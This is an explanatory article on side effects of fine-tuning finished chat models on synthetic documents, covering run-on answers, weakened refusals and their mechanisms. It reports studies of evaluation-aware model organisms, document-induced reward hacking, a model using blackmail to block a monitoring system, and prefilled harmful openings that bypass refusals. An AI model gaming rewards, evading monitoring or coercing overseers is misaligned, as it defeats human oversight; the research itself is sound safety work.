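# Side effects of fine-tuning a finished language model on documents, whatever the documents say

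## What is document fine-tuning of a finished model, and what is a content-independent effect?

Document fine-tuning is the further training of a language model on text without conversational turns, such as news articles, lab reports or forum posts. AI safety researchers mostly apply it to chat models that a developer has already trained to be helpful assistants. They want to know whether training a model on thousands of documents that assert a claim will make it act as though the claim were true, or whether documents describing a trait will produce the trait. This often happens, but the training also changes the model in unintended ways. Answers may run on past their natural end, refusals may weaken, and the assistant's manner may drift. Some of these changes can occur even when the documents have nothing to do with the trait under study, and these are called content-independent effects.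 Researchers have to subtract them before attributing a change to what the documents say.

### From raw text to a finished model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the tokens before it. *Chat templates*, a guide from the model-hosting company Hugging Face, explains that chat models also just continue a sequence of tokens. In pretraining, a developer trains the network to make this prediction across an enormous body of text. OpenAI's *gpt-oss* model card reports trillions of tokens for its two open models. The result is a base model, which may respond to a question by answering it or by writing more questions in the same style.

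Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. The developer typically fine-tunes the model on example conversations, then strengthens the desired behaviour with reinforcement learning or by training directly on comparisons of better and worse answers. A finished model has been through post-training and is ready for use. The untouched model is the finished model before any document fine-tuning, and it is the baseline for every comparison.

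Post-training also ties the assistant's behaviour to a format. A conversation reaches the model as one long string, which the chat template divides into turns with fixed markers. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us* shows that in Qwen, Alibaba's model family, each message opens with a marker and the word "user" or "assistant" and closes with another marker. To get a reply, the software formats the conversation so far, opens a new assistant turn and lets the model continue. Generation continues until the model produces the closing marker, called the end-of-turn token.

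Some base models are less familiar with these markers than others. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which the small Qwen3-1.7B-Base answered chat-formatted prompts with gibberish, and calls the chat format "a post-training artefact". For the newer Qwen3.5-9B-Base, Qwen trained the control tokens before release so that efficient fine-tuning would work with the template, though Qwen still does not intend that model for direct interaction.

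### What the training loss counts

Fine-tuning adjusts the network to reduce a loss, the average surprise of the model at the tokens it should have predicted:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{\sum_t m_t}\sum_t m_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $m_t$ is 1 if the token counts towards the loss and 0 otherwise. In chat fine-tuning, researchers commonly set $m_t$ to 1 only inside the assistant's turns. The model's predictions then still depend on the user's words, but the model isn't trained to produce them. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual of a widely used training library, describes a setting for this.

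Document fine-tuning normally sets $m_t$ to 1 everywhere, so the model is trained to predict even headlines, bylines and boilerplate, just as in pretraining. The documents also have no turns, so the model isn't trained to start an answer or to end one with the end-of-turn token.

Most of these experiments use LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. For a weight matrix $W$, the adapted version is

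$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where $B$ has $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. The rank $r$ limits how complex the change can be. A matrix of 5,000 by 5,000 has 25 million entries; a rank-64 adapter for it has 640,000. That makes LoRA cheap, but it doesn't guarantee a small change in behaviour.

### The synthetic-document pipeline

The documents in this research are usually written by language models. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, described the now standard method, synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), in which a language model writes documents that refer to a proposition and the target model is trained on them "as if they were additional pre-training data". The team, based mainly at the AI company Anthropic, began with a "universe context", a detailed description of a world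 in which the proposition is true, and extracted key facts from it. For each fact, a language model listed kinds of document that might mention it, expanded each kind into specific ideas, wrote the documents and revised them. The revision step at first seemed to matter a great deal, but the team later traced much of its benefit to a bug that had spoiled the first drafts.

SDF implanted all but the most implausible facts tested. A model trained on documents about an inverse-cube law of gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but it picked out the true law when shown descriptions of both laws and asked to reason about them. A follow-up paper, *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025), likewise found that SDF often, but not always, implants beliefs that meet the paper's criteria for genuine belief.

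A current recipe shows the scale. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, wanted a model that would print a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it took a prompt to be a test. Such a model, deliberately given a known trait so that others can try out methods on it, is a model organism. Their universe context described a fictional company, Guild AI, whose X100 models behave in just this way. The pipeline ran as follows:

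1. They drew 11 key facts from the description.
2. For each fact, GPT-4.1 proposed 75 document types, such as a blog post or an academic paper.
3. For each type it proposed 40 document ideas, which makes 33,000 in all.
4. For each idea it wrote between one and ten documents. The corpus came to 164,470 documents and about 90 million tokens, or roughly 550 tokens apiece.
5. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on the corpus for one pass of next-token prediction, with a rank-64 LoRA and $\alpha = 128$, and merged the adapter into the weights.

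Further training on edited chat transcripts then taught the model to stop discussing the sign in its reasoning. Donnelly and colleagues call Qwen3.5-27B their "base model", meaning the model they built on, but it is a finished model that Qwen labels "post-trained". Researchers in this field commonly use "base" both for the model they start from and for a model that has only been pretrained, so the two senses are easy to confuse.

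Other recipes are very different. *Propensities Please* (2026) used two million tokens in 1,000 documents and a rank-32 LoRA. *Model Organisms of Collusion* (2026) used about 310 million tokens, a fifth of them ordinary web text, and updated every parameter. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on some 56,000 synthetic documents mixed with an equal amount of ordinary pretraining text. The share of ordinary text, here 50 per cent, is called the dilution. Jose and Stastny also put a tag, DOCTAG, before each document and excluded the tag from the loss. The tag is supposed to keep the implanted fact from surfacing in unrelated conversations. Donnelly and colleagues left it out because they wanted the sign to appear everywhere. *Propensities Please* reports that the exact training settings matter little for implanting facts, as long as the tokens per fact and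 the total movement of the weights stay constant. Side effects may be more sensitive to the settings, and corpus sizes differ 150-fold, so it would be rash to assume that a side effect measured under one recipe also occurs under another.

### Why start from a finished model?

Fine-tuning a finished model on documents is unusual because plain documents normally belong to pretraining, and conversations come afterwards. A more natural experiment would insert the documents between these two stages. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) does this by training on synthetic documents about a model's specification, the statement of how it should behave, before alignment fine-tuning.

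Few outside groups can copy this with a leading model, because developers rarely publish their post-training data. The OLMo and Apertus models are exceptions. *Represented but misread* (2026) included them because their training data are known and their developers released checkpoints after each stage of post-training. Even with the data, repeating several stages of post-training for every new corpus takes far more compute than one LoRA run. Some open models also have no released base version. The usual example is gpt-oss, which OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* presents as already post-trained.

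Researchers know that training a finished model on documents is a compromise. In the discussion below *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, a set of working notes from the safety organisation Apollo Research, a reader asked about training gpt-oss on documents after post-training. The reply was that this is "definitely not ideal", because it produces more gibberish and lowers benchmark scores, but that it is useful for getting models to act on false information. Another participant's team instead runs synthetic document finetuning (SDF) on Nemotron 3 120B before its own post-training. The team reports that the resulting models act on the implanted knowledge and match the capabilities of a version without SDF, but that this approach takes more computing and slows experiments.

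### What researchers measure

Format covers whether the model still gives proper chat answers, which follow instructions about form, stay in the assistant's role and end instead of running on. A common test is IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with explicit instructions.

Refusals are usually measured by the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model complies with. The requests come from collections such as HarmBench and StrongREJECT, and are sometimes wrapped in a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around the model's refusals. Some papers instead report a safety score, where higher means safer. Wang and colleagues, for instance, describe a fall in HarmBench score from 0.96 to 0.90 as a slight increase in harmfulness.

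A model's persona is how it presents itself, including the name and maker it gives, its tone, and whether it speaks as an AI assistant. Some researchers also look inside the network for persona features, which are directions in its internal activity that correspond to character traits such as sarcasm.

Broader alignment concerns harmful behaviour outside the subject of the training data. Its best-known failure is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, use the standard measurement. They ask eight open-ended questions, sample 30 answers to each, and have GPT-4o-mini score every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. The misalignment rate is the share of answers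 with alignment below 30 and coherence above 50. The incoherence rate is the share with coherence below 50. The two rates have to be reported together because incoherent answers can't count as misaligned, so a low misalignment rate may come from either a well-behaved model or a broken one.

### Splitting a change in two

Take any of these scores. Let $U$ be the untouched model's score and $T$ the score of the model trained on the target corpus, the documents that carry the fact or trait. Let $C$ be the score after an otherwise identical run on a control corpus, documents without the trait content. Then

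$$T - U = (C - U) + (T - C)$$

The content-independent effect is the change that also appears when a model is trained on unrelated documents, and the content effect is the rest of the change. Suppose an untouched model complies with 4 per cent of harmful requests, a model trained on documents about a scheming AI with 16 per cent, and a model trained on gardening articles with 13 per cent. The scheming documents raised compliance by 12 percentage points and the gardening articles raised it by 9, so the content-independent effect is 9 points and the content effect is 3 points.

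The equation holds for any value of $C$, because $C$ cancels. The choice of control determines how $T - U$ is split between the two effects. If the control were neutral reports about AI products instead of gardening articles, and it scored 15 per cent, the content effect would shrink from three points to one. The two bracketed terms can also have opposite signs. If training on documents as such weakens refusals while these particular documents strengthen them, $T - U$ may be zero even though both effects are large.

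Published comparisons often give only one of the differences. Vetter and colleagues, working with question-and-answer data, compared a model trained on subtly harmful medical advice with one trained on good medical advice, so that the effects of medical training as such would cancel. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the misalignment rate was 22.92 per cent after the harmful advice and 0.42 per cent (one answer out of 240) after the good advice, which is a convincing measurement of $T - C$. Donnelly and colleagues compared their finished organism with untouched Qwen3.5-27B, which gives $T - U$. The lack of a control model hardly matters for the section sign. The untouched model printed it on fewer than 1 per cent of prompts in every test set, while the organism printed it on 90.8 per cent of the questions in MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and training on a gardening corpus would not cause that.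 The organism's answers also became much shorter and its capability scores slightly lower, but $T - U$ can't show whether those changes came from what the documents said or from the several rounds of training.

If training on two sets of documents changes a behavior in opposite directions, the comparison is informative even without a neutral control, because a side effect common to all document training cannot account for both changes. Hu, Wright and colleagues report preliminary results of this kind from Anthropic in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means gaming a task's score instead of doing the task. Documents that discussed reward hacking without demonstrating it could raise or lower the model's own rate of it.

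### Degrees of independence

"Independent of content" is not one condition. An effect may follow from training on any text at all, from any machine-written text, or from any text about AI systems, whatever it says about them. With a control for each, the total change splits further:

$$T - U = (C_{\text{web}} - U) + (C_{\text{syn}} - C_{\text{web}}) + (C_{\text{AI}} - C_{\text{syn}}) + (T - C_{\text{AI}})$$

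$C_{\text{web}}$ comes from ordinary human text, $C_{\text{syn}}$ from machine-written text on unrelated subjects, and $C_{\text{AI}}$ from machine-written text about AI that takes no side on the trait. Only the last bracket is strictly an effect of the trait content. A researcher who uses web text as the only control adds the last three brackets together and calls the sum a content effect.

There is some evidence for each degree, but its quality is uneven. VentureBeat's *This researcher turned OpenAI’s open weights model gpt-oss-20b* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on ordinary web text alone moved gpt-oss-20b considerably closer to base-model behaviour.

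Machine-written corpora have quirks unrelated to their subject. For example, Apollo Research once counted 439,000 occurrences of the name "Sarah Chen" in its synthetic data. Such text may also affect a model differently from human prose. Vetter and colleagues found that human-written web documents about villains and domination did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, while machine-written question-and-answer pairs derived from the same material did. But the pairs also differed from the documents in format, so the result cannot be attributed to machine phrasing alone.

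The case that any text about AI can have an effect, whatever it says, comes from OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, which studied a model that had not yet been post-trained. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AIs choosing well, another on 230,000 about AIs choosing badly, and gave a third no such documents. All three then went through the same reasoning-focused post-training. On the chat evaluations, both document-trained copies scored at or above the third, and on most of them they scored similarly to each other. OpenAI suggests that the documents made alignment more salient, whether the AIs in them chose well or badly. That may be right, but the third copy had no extra text of any kind, so the gain could equally come from training on 340 million more tokens of any text.

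A result on a finished model is ambiguous in the same way. Jose and Stastny trained the model on synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as an acceptable way to help developers find flaws. Even before any reinforcement learning, the model behaved worse in one test, where it could use blackmail to stop the installation of a monitoring system. Changing the amount of web text mixed in with the documents didn't help. Jose and Stastny suspect that the misalignment comes with the belief itself, which would make it a content effect. Training on documents that discuss reward hacking at the same length without approving of it would test this, because varying the amount of web text can't separate the effect of the documents' subject from that of their message.

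## Why would plain documents change how a chat model behaves?

Gardening articles contain nothing about refusing requests or ending an answer. If training on them changes either behavior, the cause must be how the training alters the network. Five mechanisms could be responsible, and several may operate at once. Most of the evidence for them comes from pretrained models or from fine-tuning on questions and answers, so applying it to a finished model trained on documents requires some inference.

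### Lost chat habits

The simplest mechanism follows from the loss function. At each position the network gives every token $i$ in its vocabulary a score $z_i$, known as a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If the next token in the document is $y$, the loss at that position is $-\log p_y$, which equals $-z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$. Its derivative with respect to each logit is

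$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_i} = p_i - \mathbb{1}[i = y]$$

where the last term is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. Gradient descent moves the logits the opposite way. With step size $\eta$, the correct token's logit rises by $\eta(1 - p_y)$ and every other logit falls by $\eta p_i$, in proportion to that token's probability. The end-of-turn token never occurs in a plain document, so it is never the correct token and its logit only ever falls.

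Suppose that a paragraph in an article has just ended, that only three continuations are possible, and that $\eta = 1$:

| Next token | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line break (correct) | 0.50 | +0.50 | 0.68 |
| "The" | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0.18 |
| End-of-turn token | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.14 |

A single step cuts the probability of stopping by about a third. But the effect is negligible wherever the end-of-turn token was already very unlikely. In mid-sentence its probability might be one in a million, and its logit would then fall by a millionth. A finished model may assign the token almost no probability anywhere in raw text without chat markers, in which case the direct effect is tiny throughout the corpus. The token's probability can also rise while its logit falls. If the model had put 0.90 on a wrong word and 0.05 each on the correct word and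 the end-of-turn token, the same step would raise the end-of-turn token to about 0.09, because the wrong word loses so much probability.

The push must also carry over from documents to conversations. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, express the effect of one training step on context $x_u$ on the predictions in another context $x_o$ as

$$\Delta \log p(\cdot \mid x_o) \approx -\eta \, A(x_o)\, K(x_o, x_u)\, \big(p(\cdot \mid x_u) - e_y\big)$$

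The last factor is the gradient derived above, where $e_y$ is a vector with 1 at the correct token and 0 elsewhere. $A$ accounts for the softmax. $K$ measures how much the two contexts depend on the same weights in the same way. If it is close to zero, training on one context has little effect on the model's predictions in the other. In a demonstration with handwritten digits, training on a 4 also raised the probability of the label "4" for images of 9s, which look similar, but had little effect on digits that look different.

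Fine-tuning on documents may cause run-on answers indirectly. The model learns that a completed paragraph is followed by another one. If the end of a paragraph resembles the end of an answer closely enough, tokens that continue the text also become more likely at the end of answers, even if the end-of-turn token's own logit has barely changed. This may be why Apollo Research couldn't fix the problem just by appending stop tokens to its documents. *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* also reports that Apollo applied LoRA to the unembedding layer, the final matrix that converts internal activity into logits. Every context shares that matrix, so changes made while training on documents can also affect chat answers that way.

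There is good evidence that small probability changes affect chat behaviour. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) used three handwritten rules to adjust the output of the base model Llama-2-7B without training it. One rule steadily raised the probability of ending the text, one penalised repetition and one shifted the probabilities of 15 fixed words. With the rules, the model won 24.4 per cent of comparisons against an instruction-tuned version of itself, up from 2.4 per cent without them. Removing the rule about ending cut this to 10.4 per cent, a bigger drop than removing either of the others.

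Hewitt and colleagues also trained base models only on poems or mathematics problems in a chat format, and the models then followed unrelated instructions reasonably well. Chat habits arise so easily that they may survive training on documents wherever a user's prompt looks unlike those documents. However, *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners* (2024) reports that models trained on raw documents for several epochs had trouble keeping to a question-and-answer format. The researchers added 64 question-and-answer pairs to the documents to prevent this.

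Leaving the end-of-turn token out of the softmax during document training could separate the direct push from the indirect one, because the token's logit would then receive no direct push. If answers still run on, the indirect push is responsible. Whether the push is direct or indirect, the model should become less likely to stop at the natural end of an answer, whatever the documents are about. If the push is indirect, the effect should be larger when the documents are long, because more of their paragraph breaks are followed by more text.

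### Shallow safety training

Refusals may be easy to disturb because they depend on a few tokens. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1 per cent of its answers to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The unaligned base model gave harmful answers to 68.6 per cent of the same requests, but the rate fell to 2.1 per cent when the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". The base model had already learned from ordinary text how a refusal continues, so safety training only had to make the opening likely.

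The researchers then compared the aligned and base models token by token along harmful answers. The two sets of predictions differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less afterwards. In the extreme case, the probability of a harmful answer $h$ to a request $x$ factors as

$$p(h \mid x) = p(h_1 \mid x)\; p(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

and training lowers only the first factor. Suppose a model opens with a refusal 99 per cent of the time, and complies 60 per cent of the time when it doesn't. It then complies with 0.6 per cent of requests. If further training lowers the share of refusal openings to 80 per cent, compliance rises to 12 per cent, although no prediction after the opening has changed. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer themselves, the chat model's attack success rate was 42.1 per cent.

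Ordinary safety training rarely teaches a model to stop partway through a harmful answer. People who write example answers don't begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it is hardly ever penalised for what follows one.

Harmless fine-tuning can disturb the openings of a model's refusals. Ten training steps on Samsum, a set of dialogue summaries, raised the success rate of attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 1.5 to 22.1 per cent, and more than 600 steps raised it only to 25.5 per cent. The chat model had learned to begin ordinary answers with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but the summaries had no such preamble. This mismatch produced large gradients on the first tokens, and Qi and colleagues suggest that the resulting updates may have spilled over to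 the refusal openings.

However, their own checks suggest that much of this damage was avoidable. When they raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps, a common precaution called warm-up, the rate after Samsum training was 3.8 per cent instead of 23.4, and the summaries were just as good. Their proposed remedy, a penalty on changes to the first five tokens, added little on this dataset, giving 3.2 per cent with warm-up and 23.1 per cent without it. The penalty mattered far more when the fine-tuning data were harmful, where warm-up alone left the rate at 89.4 per cent and adding the penalty lowered it to 4.6. The damage also depended on the model. Samsum training raised the rate for Gemma-1.1-7B-IT only from 1.8 to 2.0 per cent.

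Plain documents don't contain the opening words of an answer, so the mismatch over "Sure" can't arise. Training on them can only affect how the model begins a refusal by changing weights it uses for both documents and conversations. Apollo's recipe in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* also has a 300-step warm-up, so large early updates would be an unlikely cause of lost refusals there.

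Later work complicates the idea that safety training affects only the first few tokens of an answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes inserting the markers that open an assistant turn into the middle of harmful answers. At those markers, the model's internal activity clearly indicated that the text was harmful, and this signal grew stronger further into the answer. It was much weaker at ordinary answer tokens. So a model can recognise harm deep into an answer without acting on it. Document training could leave that recognition intact but weaken its influence on the answer's opening words. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) shows that how far into an answer safety training reaches depends on the training method. On its measure, standard preference training suppressed unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 by 3.3 on average, and a staged version by 9.0.

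If models lose refusals because their safety training is shallow, a model with deeper safety training should lose fewer when trained on the same documents. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to return to a refusal after a harmful beginning, and fine-tuning on harmless question-and-answer data then damaged its safety less. A model trained on documents should also differ from the original mainly in the first few tokens of its answers to harmful requests.

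### A return towards pretraining

Post-training uses far less data than pretraining. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that this imbalance makes its results fragile, and they call the tendency to slip back towards pretrained behaviour elasticity. Their argument relies on data compression:

1. A model that predicts text well can also compress it well, because the ideal code for a token with probability $p$ is $-\log_2 p$ bits long. The training loss is therefore a measure of compression.
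2. They treat the model as compressing three datasets together: a huge pretraining set $D_1$, a small alignment set $D_2$ and an even smaller set $D_3$ of later fine-tuning data. Each set counts in proportion to its size.
3. As $D_3$ grows, the model compresses both earlier sets less well, but the alignment set suffers much more.

In symbols, with $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ as the normalised compression rates of the first two sets and $l = |D_3|/|D_2|$,

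$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right), \qquad k = \frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|} \gg 1$$

where $\Theta$ means "of the same order as". If the pretraining set is a thousand times larger than the alignment set, the fit to the alignment data worsens on the order of a thousand times faster. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weak spring much further than the stiff one.

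One set of experiments used checkpoints saved during fine-tuning, and compared training later checkpoints on the outputs of earlier ones with doing the reverse. Training later checkpoints on earlier outputs gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though sometimes by a tiny margin (0.1719 against 0.1721). The later checkpoints had also had more training, which might lower their loss for reasons unrelated to elasticity. In a second set, models were trained on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive examples, such as safe answers, and then on up to 2,000 negative ones. The scores of models with more positive training fell faster and ended up lower. The initial fall was also steeper in larger models and in those with more pretraining.

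The main weakness of this evidence for document fine-tuning is that the later data contradicted the earlier data, with unsafe answers following safe ones and negative film reviews following positive ones. A model that becomes less safe after training on unsafe answers shows an effect of content, and Ji and colleagues did not test neutral documents. The theorem also describes a model trained on all three datasets jointly, whereas in real training the datasets are used in sequence. It assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data, which the researchers name as their main theoretical limitation.

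The theorem also accounts only for the size of the datasets, but their similarity matters too. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of Llama-2-7B on 5,000 safety examples similar to the data of a later task, and another on 5,000 dissimilar ones. Both began with a harmfulness score of about 7 per cent. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers, the score was 44.67 per cent for the copy with similar safety data and 39.67 per cent for the other. Dataset size can't explain that five-point gap. But both scores rose by more than 30 points, so most of the damage occurred whether or not the data were similar.

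*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) proposes that the training examples that make a model return toward its pretrained behavior are mainly those that differ sharply from the aligned model's own predictions. If so, unusual human prose might erode post-training more than machine-written documents, which tend to be easy for a language model to predict.

*Balancing Continuous Pre-Training and Instruction Fine-Tuning* (2024) provides some evidence from further pretraining Llama 3 8B Instruct on new plain text. The model's average score had fallen by 2.7 points after 100 million tokens and by 3 points after a billion. An early fall followed by a much slower decline fits elasticity, but ordinary forgetting could produce the same pattern. The largest drop on the instruction-following test also kept growing, from 5.7 to 10 points.

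Elasticity differs from ordinary forgetting in that training on documents should move a chat model closer to its own base model, not just away from its earlier behavior. Researchers can check this by comparing the predictions of the base model, the original chat model and the document-trained model on the same chat prompts, if the developer has released the base model. Unrelated documents should also erode whatever was trained last on little data, whether or not it is desirable, so a deliberately trained bad trait should fade just as refusals do.

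### A constant offset in the activations

Training on a narrow corpus can also shift a network's internal activity by a roughly constant amount, even on text that has nothing to do with the corpus. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, measured this shift in 33 narrowly trained models, 20 of them made by synthetic document fine-tuning. They ran each model and its untouched version on 10,000 samples of ordinary pretraining text and averaged the difference at each of the first five tokens:

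$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(h_j^{\text{trained}}(x_n) - h_j^{\text{untouched}}(x_n)\right)$$

Here $h_j(x_n)$ is the activity in the middle layer at token $j$ of text $x_n$. These are the first tokens of any text, whereas the tokens that matter for shallow safety training are the first tokens of an answer.

The subject of the training was easy to read from the average difference, but often didn't show in the model's ordinary answers. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words most closely associated with the difference included "Culinary" and "masterful". When the researchers scaled up the difference, added it to that model's activity and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model wrote about cake-baking methods. An AI agent with access to such results and up to five exchanges with the models identified the broad subject of the training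 in 91 per cent of cases, compared with 39 per cent for an agent that could only chat with the models, even with 50 exchanges.

The likely cause is overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a constant offset towards baking lowers the loss on all of them, and the model never has to learn when that offset is appropriate. To test this, Minder and colleagues took the trained model's activity along the offset and replaced it with the original model's. The loss on the training documents rose in all three models tested. On ordinary web text, the loss fell in two of them, a Qwen and a Llama model, which means the offset had made them worse at predicting that text. In the third, Gemma3 1B, it rose slightly, about as much as when the same replacement was made along unrelated directions.

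The offset seems to arise because the corpus is uniform, whatever its subject. Fine-tuning doesn't always produce one, since broad chat training left little or no detectable trace. The direction of the offset reflects the documents' content, so a baking corpus produces a lean towards baking, and a gardening corpus would presumably produce one towards gardening. Neutral documents about AI should produce much the same AI offset as documents that describe a scheming AI, so even a strong offset isn't necessarily evidence about the trait under study.

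Mixing in unrelated text weakens the offset. Minder and colleagues added web text to 40,000 training documents, and even one web text for every ten documents made a marked difference. With as many web texts as documents, the agent could no longer reliably identify the documents' subject. Models also learned the false facts less well, most noticeably Llama 3.2 1B.

They did not measure refusals or persona, so we don't know whether the offset causes any of the side effects seen in chat. Removing the offset while a document-trained model answers would test this. If the offset is responsible, refusals and persona should return to what they were before the fine-tuning, and diluting the documents with web text should shrink the side effects along with the offset. Dilution did not change Jose and Stastny's blackmail result, so the offset probably doesn't explain it.

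### Topic and style move separately from facts

A document has a topic and a style as well as factual claims, and a model doesn't learn all three at the same speed. In *Dissecting Learning and Forgetting in Language Model Finetuning*, Zhang and Wu (2024) fine-tuned three pretrained models (GPT-2 XL and two sizes of Llama 2) on up to a million biomedical abstracts. They wanted to know how much of the change came from biomedical knowledge and how much from learning to write like an abstract.

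They needed test texts that differed in only one respect, so they had ChatGPT rewrite 1,000 abstracts in several ways. One rewrite turned a description of a rare tumour into a description of financial fraud with the same sentence structure. Another kept the medical facts but began "So, there's this thing called myeloid sarcoma". A third kept the subject and style but made the facts false. They also rewrote 1,000 ordinary web texts. Human judges found that about 95 per cent of the rewrites followed the instructions. For two styles $A$ and $B$, the model's preference is then the average difference in log-probability between the paired texts:

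$$\log \frac{p(\text{style } A \mid \text{topic})}{p(\text{style } B \mid \text{topic})} \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log p(x_i^A) - \log p(x_i^B)\right]$$

Topic and style accounted for most of the improvement on abstracts and most of the deterioration on web text, and facts for only a small part. The models came to favour the academic style over a casual one, and even more strongly over rap lyrics, which are further from an abstract. The changes in topic and style were largely independent. Both were strongest in the first ten tokens of a text, where between 1,000 and 10,000 documents were enough to teach them. Later in the text they were weaker but kept growing. The models learned facts slowly, and about equally at all positions.

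Zhang and Wu found that low-rank training (LoRA) of about 0.02 per cent of the parameters taught topic and style about as well as full fine-tuning, but held back the learning of facts on large corpora. A small adapter is therefore a poor safeguard against this kind of side effect. Raising the learning rate strengthened the topic and style preferences without improving the learning of facts, so a lower rate may offer a better balance.

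In these experiments, mixing in Wikipedia text reduced the preferences only modestly, whereas dilution had a large effect on the activation offset. This may be because the two studies measured different things. Minder and colleagues tested whether the subject could be read from the network's activity on unrelated text, while Zhang and Wu measured the probability of whole passages. An offset may become hard to read while the preference for the training style remains. Zhang and Wu also mixed in small amounts of general text, while Minder and colleagues used up to two web texts per document.

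Zhang and Wu did not study finished models, and they acknowledge that topic, style and facts can't be separated cleanly, because technical vocabulary is part of both content and style. Still, the way a chat assistant writes is a style, and news articles and lab reports contain little of it. A model trained on them should give answers that read more like reports, even if it learns none of the facts.

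The same controlled rewriting could test this on a chat model. Researchers would write one set of facts both as formal reports and as casual posts, then train a copy of the finished model on each version. Both copies should learn the facts about equally well, but their manner in unrelated conversations should differ. If leaving the first ten tokens of every document out of the loss reduces that difference without much effect on how well the copies learn the facts, that would be further evidence that the model learns style mainly from the openings of documents.

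## What happens to the form and competence of the answers?

### Answers that don't stop

The easiest side effect to see is that the model answers the question but then, instead of producing an end-of-turn token, continues with random tokens or text that looks like pretraining data. Apollo Research's 2026 notes on synthetic document fine-tuning call this gibberish. Kimi K2.5 almost never did this, while gpt-oss-120b could do it in 2 to 10 per cent of its answers.

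Apollo suspected that training on documents without chat formatting had made the model unlearn the stop token. Appending stop tokens to the documents did not fix this, possibly because the documents were long. They averaged about 2,100 tokens, roughly four times as long as many of those Slocum and colleagues used, so each contained many finished paragraphs but only one stop token. Training on the same facts in short and long documents would show whether length matters.

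Two other remedies worked. Apollo leaves them out of its current experiments to isolate the effect of the documents, since a remedy would add another difference between the trained model and the untouched one.

Apollo also ran into a more drastic change of format while trying to get models to use an implanted fact during a test. The team pasted the actual test prompts in front of the training documents, which improved recall more than anything else it tried. But some models then began to write in the style of pretraining text and became much worse chat assistants, and Apollo largely gave up the method. Ren and Sutherland's formula would predict this. The document and the conversation begin with identical words, so the model learns directly that a document follows such a prompt.

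Apollo's notes include no training run on a neutral corpus for either problem. A false fact about regulators or baking seems unlikely to produce random tokens, so the run-on answers probably don't depend on what the documents say. Training on gardening articles of the same length, with the same settings, would show how much of the 2 to 10 per cent remains without the target documents.

### Following instructions after training on news

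The lower benchmark scores Apollo acknowledged were on IFEval and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU). The team had not been tracking general capabilities because it was studying changes in behaviour. It ran the two tests on some of its document-trained models only after a reader asked.

An older experiment gives a cleaner measurement because its documents were not written to teach a trait. For *Balancing Continuous Pre-Training and Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a team at Samsung Research collected about two million news articles published between December 2023 and September 2024, averaging 650 tokens each. The team trained both the base and the finished Instruct versions of Llama 3 8B on up to a billion tokens of these articles. The change in the Instruct model therefore directly estimates the effect of ordinary human text, $C_{\text{web}} - U$.

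| Test (per cent correct) | Instruct, untouched | +100M tokens | +500M tokens | +1B tokens | Base, untouched | Base, +1B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, all instructions in a prompt followed | 35.3 | 29.2 | 26.8 | 22.6 | 9.1 | 9.8 |
| GSM8K, lenient marking | 75.1 | 69.2 | 68.1 | 68.0 | 49.6 | 47.1 |
| GSM8K, strict marking | 75.0 | 65.4 | 59.7 | 55.4 | 49.2 | 39.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 39.7 | 36.4 | 35.8 | 35.5 | 34.5 | 35.5 |
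| MMLU | 63.8 | 66.0 | 65.4 | 65.5 | 62.1 | 63.6 |
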